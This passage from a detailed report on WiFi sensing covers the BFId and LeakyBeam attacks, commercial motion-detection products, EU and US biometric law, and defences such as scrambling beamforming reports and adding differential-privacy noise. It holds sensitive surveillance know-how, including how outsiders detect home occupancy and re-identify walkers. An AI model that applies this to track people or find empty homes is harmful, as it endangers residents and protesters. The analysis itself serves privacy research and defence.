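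The evidence is stronger for following a walker's position than for linking sightings between places. The tracking evidence, however, covers one person at a time, in a room where the operator knows the device positions and the walker's starting point, and with a receiver that measures CSI many times a second. The evidence for linking sightings comes mainly from one laboratory in Santa Barbara, with groups of no more than eight people and equipment the researchers had placed themselves.

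Even a system that matched XModal-ID's 85% accuracy would have trouble linking visitors between two cafés. If each café had 1,000 visitors a day and 100 people went to both, it would have to compare a million pairs of walks. Assuming it missed 15% of the true matches and wrongly accepted 15% of the other pairs, it would find 85 of the 100 true links but also produce about 150,000 false ones.

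## Surveillance risks, products in use and the law

An observer who wants to know whether someone returns to the same café can train and use the model in that one room, with one access point. Near-chance results in new rooms therefore do not rule out this kind of surveillance, which is also what Todt and colleagues had in mind when they called BFId an attack on privacy.

### The BFId threat model

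The observer they describe only listens. A WiFi device within range records all the time, but the observer learns only now and then who is walking. The aim is to link a recording of a known person with a later one in which that person may or may not appear. The argument that this threatens people in public places rests on four premises:

1. Anyone in range can read the beamforming reports without joining the network.
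2. The reports identify the person who is walking.
3. The observer can label some recordings, for example with the address of a phone that the person sometimes carries.
4. Recordings from one occasion still match the person on another.

An observer can harm people without knowing their names. Todt and colleagues compare the situation to recognising the same stranger on the bus to work every day. The observer can later learn a person's name from another source.

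In their main example, an oppressive state uses a coffee shop's WiFi to record people on their way to a protest. Later, its militia waits near the shop and confronts them when they pass on an ordinary walk. The state could also identify people beforehand with the phone-address method described earlier, and so catch protesters who leave their phones at home, as civil rights organisations often recommend.

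The state has much less data if it starts recording on the day of the protest. Someone who passes the shop every day with a phone supplies many labelled walks, but someone recorded only on the way to the protest supplies one, or two if they come back the same way. The BFId network was still more than 90% accurate with eight training walks per person, but nobody seems to have tested it with one. The recording shows only that a person passed the shop, not that they were going to the protest.

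### How well the premises hold

There is strong evidence that outsiders can read the reports. It includes the BFId recordings and LeakyBeam, an attack by Xiao and colleagues that collected reports from 20 metres outside a building. They found that manufacturers typically have devices send these reports with simple modulation and strong error correction, which protects them from noise and lets them travel further.

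Everyday traffic may trigger fewer reports than the laboratory traffic did. Todt and colleagues tested how this would affect accuracy by removing more and more reports from each walk and retraining the network, and accuracy fell only slightly. But they removed the reports at even intervals, so the test does not cover the long gaps that occur in real traffic.

Reports have been shown to identify walkers among 161 enrolled people within one visit. The method is untested on strangers, and even a good verification system would produce many false alarms in a café. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to represent a smart city or a large organisation. They would like recordings of thousands of people, but consider this beyond the means of academic researchers. They think the threat they have demonstrated applies to public spaces and small or medium-sized organisations.

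Nobody has tested the labelling step. In BFId the researchers knew who was walking. A real observer who relied on phone addresses would need each address to stay the same over several visits. A phone that joins the café's network often keeps one random address there for many visits, which is enough for a label. Some phones change it every few weeks, and a phone that only passes by usually changes its address more often. The threat model allows labels from any source, so an observer could use a card payment instead of a phone address.

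The weakest premise is that a person stays recognisable over time. When the MultiGait participants returned after about three months, the BFId network identified them from beamforming reports about 1% of the time, and the BFId paper lists long-term robustness as an open question. However, the observer in the threat model keeps recording and can keep retraining, so the relevant gap is between the last labelled walk and the walk to be recognised. For someone who passes the café every morning, that gap may be a single day. There are no published results for beamforming reports at gaps between one hour and three months.

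The connected devices must also stay where they are, because the network failed when the receiver's position changed. The most plausible target is therefore a small, stable group in one place, such as the staff of an office whose printer and television never move. People in a crowd on the way to a protest would be much harder to identify, because many of them walk together and the system has not been trained on most of them.

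### Comparison with cameras

Todt and colleagues consider WiFi surveillance worse than cameras in two respects, one of which is stealth. People know what a camera is for, and the law may restrict its use, but they associate a router with internet access. A protester might avoid a street with cameras but walk past a café's access point without suspecting it. The researchers call this an "inverse panopticon", after the prison design in which inmates behaved as if guards were always watching, because people tracked through WiFi behave as if nobody is watching.

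An observer also may not have to install anything, because homes and shops are full of WiFi devices that their owners rarely update. Todt and colleagues mention coffee makers as devices an attacker could take over.

Cameras are still the more practical tool today. Felix Morsbach, one of the three BFId researchers, acknowledged in KIT's press release that intelligence services and criminals have easier ways to watch people, such as gaining access to security cameras or video doorbells. In the MultiGait results, the best depth-camera system recognised most walks by returning participants, while WiFi recognised almost none. A camera image also lets a human check the match. WiFi is more useful where a camera cannot see or would attract attention.

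### Is WiFi sensing "privacy-preserving"?

Many researchers present the lack of a camera as a benefit. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, describe systems that monitor the presence, breathing and heartbeat of elderly people or patients without contact. Other systems detect intruders, or turn off lights and heating in empty rooms. A person who needs care might accept a motion sensor in the bathroom but not a camera, and the sensor also works in the dark.

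Todt and colleagues object when papers make the same claim about systems that identify people. They list nine that call their systems privacy-preserving, including FreeSense, SenseFi and GaitSense. CAUTION states that its system would "not cause any privacy concerns". Todt and colleagues answer that WiFi is everywhere, works through walls and can record people without their consent. They add that identification makes every other kind of WiFi sensing more harmful, because it links activities to a particular person.

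The claim that WiFi sensing protects privacy is misleading for a system meant to identify people, though it is true that a WiFi recording contains no picture of anyone's face or body. Most of the benefits for care and security don't depend on identification. A fall alarm in a flat with one resident doesn't need to recognise that resident, and an alarm for an empty house only has to detect that someone is moving. Han and colleagues praise the convenience of sensing without cameras, but they also warn that hidden sensors behind a wall could reveal a household's habits.

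### Detecting whether anyone is home

Some of the most convincing evidence of a threat doesn't involve identifying anyone. LeakyBeam uses beamforming reports to detect, from outside, whether a home is occupied. It first checks the reports for changes in amplitude, which indicate that someone is moving. If it finds none, it checks for the slow, regular changes in phase that breathing causes. It treats either signal as a sign that someone is home.

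Xiao and colleagues tested the attack with eight access points in nine combinations of building and device layout, and collected about 1.6 million reports over 49 hours. It correctly reported an occupied home 82.7% of the time and an empty one 96.7% of the time. The attacker doesn't have to train it on the building, because it looks for changes in the signal over time instead of comparing the signal with stored examples of particular people. It therefore avoids the problem that makes most identification systems fail in new rooms.

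Burglars are the obvious worry, and Xiao and colleagues cite research that 86% of them try to avoid meeting the occupants. How far a burglar could trust the system depends on how often the home is empty. If it is empty half the time, a reading of "empty" is right about 85% of the time:

0.967 / (0.967 + 0.173) ≈ 0.85

If someone is home 80% of the time, the figure falls to about 58%, because missed detections then make up a larger share of the "empty" readings. Repeated readings would help, but perhaps not by much, because a person sleeping far from any WiFi device could be missed each time. A stalker who wants to know when the victim is home can rely on the system more, because an "occupied" reading is right at least 96% of the time in both cases.

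The attack assumes that the access point has more than one antenna and that the connected devices stay still. A robot vacuum cleaner could trigger it. Xiao and colleagues also describe hypothetical scenarios in which neighbours spy on each other and drones collect reports near military buildings.

When someone lives alone, detecting a person in their flat comes close to identifying them, because that person is probably the resident. Todt and colleagues also list studies that used beamforming reports to count people, measure breathing and recognise activities.

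### What companies sell

Commercial WiFi sensing detects movement. The largest recent launch came from the US internet provider Comcast, which made WiFi Motion part of its Xfinity Shield package on 18 August 2026 at no extra charge. Comcast (2026) describes it as an opt-in feature that detects motion without capturing video or images or identifying individuals. Comcast has 28 million home internet subscribers, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Comcast rolls out new AI home-security system for internet users* (2026), but only those with a recent router can use the feature, and the figure does not show how many have turned it on. 9to5Mac lists six compatible router models.

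The customer selects up to three devices that stay in one place, and the router monitors the signal between itself and each of them for disturbances. According to support pages Comcast wrote for an earlier preview, the app reports which device sensed the movement but not exactly where it happened, and keeps seven days of events. A setting that filters out pets of up to about 40 pounds (18 kg) can also miss small children. Comcast suggests lower sensitivity for homes that share walls with neighbours, which implies that the system can react to people next door, who have not opted in.

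Comcast's terms for WiFi Motion attracted more criticism than the technology. Comcast writes that it may disclose information generated by WiFi Motion to third parties "without further notice to you" in connection with a law enforcement investigation or proceeding, in a dispute to which Comcast is a party, or under a court order or subpoena. The clause begins with "subject to applicable law", but it lists investigations separately from court orders, so it does not guarantee that police will always need an order. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted it after the launch, on 2 September, in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* (2026).

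The legal requirements for such a disclosure are less clear. Comcast's 2007 handbook for police requests listed the statutes that bound the company, including the privacy rules for cable subscribers and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Both predate products that log movement inside a home, and no court seems to have ruled on how they apply to such products.

A week of motion events could show when a household sleeps, when it leaves for work and whether someone was in on a particular evening. Comcast says it does not monitor the motion or the alerts, but the record belongs to a named account, so police would not need gait recognition to connect it with a household.

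Other companies sell similar products. According to The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors* (2026), the smart-home firm Plume has offered WiFi sensing since 2020, and Linksys introduced a service in 2021 but later dropped it. Philips Hue has added sensing to its lighting, and the home-security company ADT has bought Origin Wireless, a pioneer of the technique. The article also cites TechRadar's Alex Blake, who worries that a future update could turn the feature on by default, or that hackers could use the data to find empty homes. CNET's Tyler Lacoma, however, argued that presence sensing can protect privacy better than a camera.

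### Could these products identify people?

No company appears to sell a product that identifies people by their effect on WiFi signals, and there is no public evidence that any police force uses one. This lack of evidence means less for intelligence services, because covert use would be hard to detect. Police do use related tools. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that police in Beijing and Shanghai were using camera software from the company Watrix to recognise people by their walk. In the United States, officers have used handheld radar to check whether someone was inside a house.

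An internet provider would find it easier to identify people than the outsider in the BFId threat model. Its own router can measure the channel, the chosen devices stay still, and a household has few people to tell apart. Labels would also be easy to get. A separate part of Xfinity Shield lets families organise their devices by person, so the account may already link a phone to each family member. The system could then learn how each person affects the signal when they are at home with their phone.

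Comcast says that WiFi Motion cannot identify specific people, and nothing suggests that the company is working on this. Nobody has published a test of such identification in ordinary homes, where a system would have to cope with visitors, several people moving at once and changes from day to day. But recognising one of three residents is far easier than recognising a passer-by, and customers would have no simple way to check whether a software update had added this ability.

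### European law

The European Union's definition of biometric data is broad enough to cover WiFi identification. Article 4(14) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Facial images and fingerprints are only examples. Because the definition covers both physical and behavioural characteristics, it makes little legal difference whether the BFId network recognised people by their bodies or their gait.

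Under Recital 51 of the GDPR, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it with technical means that allow identification. By the same reasoning, a recording of beamforming reports would probably become biometric data only when an observer used it to train or run a recognition model. Todt and colleagues took the cautious view in their own study and told participants that the recordings would contain biometric data protected by Article 9.

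Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which three flatmates could give but a café could not realistically obtain from everyone who walks past. Another covers processing that a law authorises for reasons of substantial public interest.

The observer probably can't avoid Article 9 by leaving out names. In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a shop uniquely identifies customers if it uses biometric data to recognize them when they return, even if it does so only to show them advertising. The example involves cameras, but the reasoning fits WiFi.

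The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but this exemption would presumably not cover a neighbour who uses a laptop to monitor the house next door. The EU's Court of Justice read the exemption narrowly in the *Ryneš* case (2014), finding that it did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath.

Under the GDPR, a WiFi Motion log of movement that doesn't identify anyone by their body wouldn't be biometric data. It would still be personal data if the provider could connect it with a customer, so the GDPR's other rules would apply.

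The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds rules for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Recital 15 lists gait among the characteristics such systems can use, and a collection of stored gait data would be a reference database. Cafés count as publicly accessible places under the Act.

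| Use of WiFi identification | Position under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Police identify people in a public place in real time | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Police search earlier recordings for a suspect | High-risk, and needs approval from a court or independent authority | Originally 2 August 2026, postponed to 2 December 2027 under the 2026 agreement |
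| A business identifies passers-by | High-risk where other law permits it, but Article 9 of the GDPR usually prohibits it | Same as above |
| Anyone detects presence without identifying people | Outside the rules on biometric identification | None |

The later date comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the new date in May 2026.

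The exceptions for real-time use cover searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes, imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious offences. Police also need a national law that allows the use, and normally prior approval. Attending a protest is not one of the exceptions, so EU police could not lawfully recognise protesters in real time merely because they had attended.

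The AI Act's specific safeguards for later searches of the café's recordings start only when its high-risk rules take effect. Until then, police must follow national law and the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement, which permits biometric identification only where strictly necessary. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security. It offers no protection in authoritarian states with heavy surveillance and little regulation, where Todt and colleagues think the danger is greatest.

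### United States law

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data, and the states define it differently. Some of the best-known laws don't mention gait:

| Law | Does the definition include gait? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | No. It lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry | Companies need a written release, and individuals can sue |
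| Texas biometric identifier law | No. The list is almost the same | Companies need consent, and the attorney general enforces it |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Yes, as "gait patterns or rhythms" | Consumers can limit some uses, and the law covers mainly larger businesses |
| Washington My Health My Data Act | Yes, if the patterns contain identifying information | Companies generally need consent, and individuals can sue |
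| Oregon Consumer Privacy Act | Yes | Companies above a certain size need consent |
| Colorado Privacy Act, as amended in 2024 | Not by name, but it covers unique behavioural patterns | Companies need consent |

The Illinois law, which has led to large settlements over face recognition, would therefore probably not help someone whom a café identified by WiFi. A measure of how the whole body reflects radio waves is not a scan of the hand or face either. California's law would give the person a better claim, but it usually would not apply to a business as small as a single café. Washington's law has no size threshold.

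These laws mostly regulate companies. The main limit on US police is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police had aimed a thermal camera at a house from the street to detect heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court held that this was a search and would normally require a warrant, because the camera was not in general public use and revealed details of the home that officers could otherwise have learned only by going inside.

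A system like LeakyBeam also reveals what is happening inside a home, but it uses a WiFi card that anyone can buy. The government could argue that the device is in general public use and that the household's own equipment broadcasts the reports into the street. The opposing argument is that the public does not ordinarily use software that turns those reports into evidence of someone's breathing. A federal appeals court faced a similar question in *United States v. Denson* (2014), after officers in Kansas used handheld radar to detect a man inside his house. The judges warned that such devices raise serious constitutional questions, but upheld the search on other grounds. Identifying someone on a public pavement would be harder to challenge under *Kyllo*, which concerned the home.

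Federal wiretapping law may not prohibit recording beamforming reports alone, though the question is unsettled. In *Joffe v. Google* (2013), a federal appeals court allowed a wiretapping lawsuit over Google's Street View cars, which had collected emails and other data from unencrypted home networks. But the law protects the contents of communications, and a beamforming report contains no message from the user.

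## Ways to prevent recognition through WiFi

The law may not stop someone from recording beamforming reports, so technical defences are important. Most published defences alter the signal or the reports so that a listener learns less from them. Others protect recordings that a company shares, or try to cause errors in the recognition model. Few protect against the network's operator, who controls the access point and receives the reports.

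### Adding noise to the training pattern

A receiver works out the channel from the known pattern at the start of each packet, so an access point can spoil the measurement by altering that pattern. It can multiply the pattern on each subcarrier by a random number g that changes with every packet. A listener then measures gH instead of the true channel H, and the random changes hide those caused by a person walking. The access point multiplies the rest of the packet by the same g, so a receiver that divides by gH still recovers the data.

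This stops a listener who measures CSI from the access point's packets, but not the operator, who can find out g, or a hacker who has taken over the access point. An observer could also get around it by bringing their own transmitter.

A separate device can add the noise instead, by picking up the signal and sending it on with random changes. Todt and colleagues put AntiSense and PhyCloak in this group. According to Xiao and colleagues, PhyCloak and a similar system, Aegis, use a radio that transmits and receives at the same time. IRShield and RF-Protect use a panel that changes how it reflects radio waves, which also works against observers who transmit their own signals. However, someone has to buy and install the extra hardware.

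Todt and colleagues wrote that noise in the training pattern greatly reduces sensing accuracy, though the studies they reviewed were mostly about locating people from channel state information (CSI). Researchers had built these defences only with software-defined radios, and Todt and colleagues expected the defences to lower data speeds. They concluded that no promising defence existed for real networks.

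Noise that hides a walker in CSI may leave beamforming reports unchanged, because the feedback matrix leaves out changes in strength or phase that are the same for all the access point's antennas. Suppose the access point has two antennas, a laptop has one, and the true channel is (0.6, 0.8). If the noise multiplies both values by 1.5, the laptop measures (0.9, 1.2). But the laptop scales its measurement to length 1 before reporting it, so it sends (0.6, 0.8) with or without the noise.

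The noise changes the report only if it differs between the access point's antennas. But then the access point receives a false description of the channel and aims its beam badly, which Todt and colleagues warn would cause lost packets.

### Scrambling the reports

Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by using noise that the access point can remove. Before each test packet, the access point picks a random matrix Q for each subcarrier and uses it to mix the signals from its antennas. Q is unitary, which means that it rotates a set of numbers without changing its overall length. The device measures

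H′ = HQ

and, without knowing about Q, sends back the feedback matrix

V′ = Q†V

The access point multiplies this by Q and recovers V, because QQ† leaves a matrix unchanged.

In the earlier example, the access point might use

Q = [0.8, −0.6; 0.6, 0.8]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The laptop then reports (0.96, 0.28) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The access point calculates 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.8, which is the true channel. A listener doesn't know Q, and the next report uses a different one.

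The customer's devices need no update, and the WiFi standard already lets an access point mix its antennas' signals as it likes. Rounding is the only source of error, because the device rounds the scrambled angles instead of the true ones. Xiao and colleagues simulated the effect on data speed, in megabits per second:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | No beamforming | Ordinary beamforming | Scrambled beamforming |
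|---|---|---|---|
| 20.7 dB | 14 | 309 | 309 |
| 22.7 dB | 279 | 310 | 310 |
| 24.7 dB | 310 | 310 | 310 |

The scramble barely affects performance. The first column also suggests that if manufacturers removed beamforming altogether, which Todt and colleagues mention as an option, devices with a strong signal would be unaffected, but those with a weaker signal could perform much worse. The drop to 14 is probably exaggerated, because the simulation kept the same transmission settings, while a real access point would switch to slower, more reliable ones.

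Scrambling reduced the accuracy of LeakyBeam, the attack that detects whether anyone is home, from 89.7% to about 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was similar on all eight access points. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether scrambling prevents identification. It would probably defeat the BFId network, which uses the raw angles, because the angles would change at random from one report to the next.

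A redesigned attack might still get some information from the average signal-to-noise ratio of each data stream, which the report includes, because scrambling doesn't alter the streams' strength. These few numbers may vary when someone moves, although they contain far less detail than the angles. The scrambling also applies only to the test packets, so it presumably wouldn't stop someone who measures CSI from the access point's other traffic.

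### Sending fewer reports

The access point controls when it requests reports, so a manufacturer could make it request them less often. The beam would then be less accurate, especially for a moving phone.

BFId is the only study here that tested a defence against identification from beamforming reports. Accuracy fell only slightly when Todt and colleagues removed reports from the walks, so they concluded that sending fewer reports is ineffective. Readings from a few points along the path may be enough to tell people apart.

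Recognition from CSI lost more accuracy when there were fewer readings, but reducing CSI readings would be worse for the network's users. A listener gets a reading from every packet the access point sends, so the access point would have to send less data.

Ordinary networks also produce more reports than one might expect from the BFId traffic settings. Xiao and colleagues measured the rate on eight access points while a connected device ran everyday applications. The rate averaged 8.1 reports a second during music streaming and 13.4 with cloud services, compared with about 10 in BFId. Even with the device idle, seven of the eight access points collected more than 4.1 reports a second, or more than 16 during a four-second walk. The exception, a D-Link model, collected about 1.3 a second in light and moderate traffic.

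### Encrypting the reports

Encrypting the reports would prevent an outsider from reading the angles, though the outsider could still see when devices sent reports. Todt and colleagues point out that an observer would then need at least the network's credentials. In a café that gives everyone its password, the protection would depend on the security protocol. Under WPA2, someone who knows the password and records a phone joining the network can work out that phone's key. The newer WPA3 prevents this.

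Encrypting the reports would not stop the café from reading them, because its access point has to decrypt them to use them. An internet provider that controls its customers' routers could read them for the same reason. An outsider could still place a receiver nearby and measure CSI directly, though that takes suitable hardware in the right position.

The main obstacle is compatibility. Todt and colleagues write that encrypting the reports would require changing the WiFi standard and could leave some devices unable to work together. Xiao and colleagues suggest using WPA3, but this would require software updates on billions of devices, including old ones, and the extra computation could burden cheap ones. An existing option, 802.11w, protects some of the frames used to manage connections, but many household devices don't support it.

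During a long changeover to encrypted reports, a single older device could undermine the protection, because BFId needed reports from only one device at a fixed position to recognise walkers. An access point could refuse to request unencrypted reports, but this would slow connections for older devices.

Xiao and colleagues also considered sending fake reports along with real ones. If the devices sent them, the access point might treat a fake one as real and aim its beam wrongly. If the access point sent them, a skilled listener might notice that they came from a different transmitter.

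### The new WiFi standards

The WiFi sensing standard, IEEE 802.11bf, is an amendment that gives devices from different manufacturers a common way to make sensing measurements. IEEE 802.11, the working group that writes the WiFi standards, published it on 26 September 2025, although some papers and press reports from 2025 and 2026 describe it as forthcoming. The paper *IEEE 802.11bf*, by Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, lists detecting people's presence and monitoring the environment among the standard's intended uses.

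The leak that BFId exploits dates from WiFi 5 and so predates the amendment. However, the amendment could make sensing easier for network operators, since they would no longer depend on one manufacturer's method.

It is less clear what the amendment does for privacy. The abstract in ANSI's catalogue entry, *IEEE 802.11bf-2025* (2025), describes changes to how devices send and receive signals and does not mention privacy, but an abstract leaves out most of a standard. Todt and colleagues wrote that the IEEE planned to standardise sensing without any privacy protections, and urged it to add some or abandon beamforming. Their paper appeared in October 2025, a few weeks after the amendment, but still described it as planned.

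A separate amendment, 802.11bi, does deal with privacy. Its title in IEEE's *Draft P802.11bi PAR modification* is "Enhanced Service with Privacy Protection". According to IEEE 802.11's *IEEE P802.11-TASK GROUP BI (EPP) MEETING UPDATE* (2026), the group listed privacy problems and then wrote requirements for solving them. It held a ballot on its fourth draft in February 2026, and the IEEE published the sixth as the final version on 23 October 2026.

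It is unclear whether 802.11bi encrypts beamforming reports. This should become easier to check in late April 2027, because the IEEE 802.11 site offers standards as free downloads six months after publication. Even if the amendment does encrypt them, it will protect people only once manufacturers adopt it, and older devices may never get it.

Another amendment, 802.11bh, concerns the phone addresses that an observer might use as labels. When a phone changes its address, the network may fail to recognise a returning customer. The abstract of *IEEE 802.11bh-2024* (mystandards.biz, 2025) describes ways to keep services such as customer support working when addresses change, and to detect a device's arrival "in a trusted environment". These methods may help a network's operator label recordings of people walking even when an outsider cannot.

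### Adding noise to shared recordings

A company that makes a fall detector may want to send its customers' recordings to a cloud service or to researchers, who need to recognise activities but not people. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the spectrograms before the company shares them.

Their method uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one recording can affect what the recipient receives. Let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ in a single recording, and M the process that adds noise. For any set of possible outputs S,

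P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, swapping one recording for another can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, apart from an allowance δ, here one in 100,000.

The software caps the overall size of each recording's data and adds random noise in proportion to the cap. It adds less noise to the parts of the spectrogram that matter most for recognising activities, because spreading the noise evenly would obscure useful detail.

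Yilmaz and colleagues tested the method on WiMANS, the public dataset of six people in three rooms. They trained one model to recognise activities from the noisy data, and others to guess who was present and where each person was:

| Noise | Activity recognised | Person identified | Location identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| ε = 1 | 86.3% | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| ε = 0.5 | 83.5% | 27.1% | 29.7% |
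| Guessing | not reported | 16.7% | 20.0% |

With ε = 0.5, activity recognition lost about six percentage points, while identification lost 55. Selective noise also worked better than evenly spread noise, which gave 78.6% accuracy for activities and 30.2% for identity. But the recipient could still identify people more often than by guessing.

The guarantee covers each three-second recording separately, so it weakens as a person contributes more of them. By the simplest rule, the ε values add up, so 20 recordings from Ana, or one minute of data, would bring the total to 10. At that value the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which gives her almost no protection. Yilmaz and colleagues use a method that gives a lower total, but it still grows with every recording. They say that protecting a whole person may require more noise.

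The guarantee is also incomplete, because the software analyses the private recordings to decide where to add less noise, and the calculation of ε does not account for this. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern of noise could reveal something about the recordings, and suggest using a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on private data.

This defence suits a company that wants to share data responsibly, but it doesn't prevent people from being identified through the company's own copy of the recordings or by someone outside listening to the WiFi signals.

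### Misleading the model

Someone who wanted to avoid recognition might try adding small, carefully chosen changes to the WiFi signal, because such changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong answer. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) tested how easily this works on five kinds of neural network. The identification data came from 14 people in a laboratory (the NTU-Fi dataset that *WhoFi* also used) and five people in ordinary buildings.

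The attack started from a correct recording and repeatedly adjusted it in the direction that most increased the score of a chosen wrong person. The researchers limited the energy of the change to between 0.01% and about 32% of the signal's energy. In the easiest version, the attacker knew everything about the model and could change the data in any way within that limit. The average success rate was 8.2% for the 14 people and 2.2% for the five. With the same freedom, attacks on activity recognition succeeded 53.5% and 75.4% of the time.

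The comparison makes identification look more robust than it is. The activity attack counted as a success if the model gave any wrong answer, but the identification attack counted only if the model named a particular other person. Someone trying to avoid recognition needs only a wrong answer, so avoiding it should be easier than these figures suggest. The people in these datasets were also easy to tell apart, as the networks scored between 97% and 100% without an attack.

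The method would be much harder to use as a defence than it was to test. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes changed the numbers after the receiver had measured them, which a person in the room couldn't do. A defender would have to transmit a signal that produces the right change at the observer's antenna, without knowing the observer's model or the antenna's position. When the researchers designed the changes on one network and tried them on another, their average success rate against identification was below 1%.

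An observer can also prepare for such changes by including them in training. After this training, the identification models correctly classified 99.9% and 98.5% of the altered recordings. All these tests used CSI, so they don't show how easily someone could mislead a model that uses beamforming reports.

### What one person can do

People have the most control at home. Some routers have a setting that turns beamforming off, which should stop devices from sending reports but slows those with weaker signals. Televisions and printers stay in one place, so an observer could use their reports for months. Connecting them by cable and turning off their WiFi prevents this. Leaving them idle is not enough, because most of the access points Xiao and colleagues tested kept requesting reports.

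Moving the remaining devices now and then should also make identification harder, because an observer would have to collect new labelled recordings of people walking after each move. Moving them would not help much against LeakyBeam, which needs no training on the home. None of these measures stops a router maker or internet provider from sensing with CSI, although customers can leave optional features such as Comcast's WiFi Motion turned off.

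In public, turning off a phone's WiFi on ordinary days would do more to prevent recognition than leaving the phone at home on the day of a protest, because the observer could not use the phone's WiFi to label recordings of how its owner walks. The observer could still get labels in other ways.

Changing clothes or walking differently is an unreliable way to avoid recognition. The BFI model still recognised people who hurried or carried a crate during the same visit, and people cannot check whether a disguise has worked on a system they cannot see. Jamming the network with radio noise is illegal in many countries and would cut off everyone else's connection.

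Someone walking past a café cannot change its access point or the devices connected to it. They also cannot tell whether anyone is recording the reports, because a listener does not have to transmit anything.
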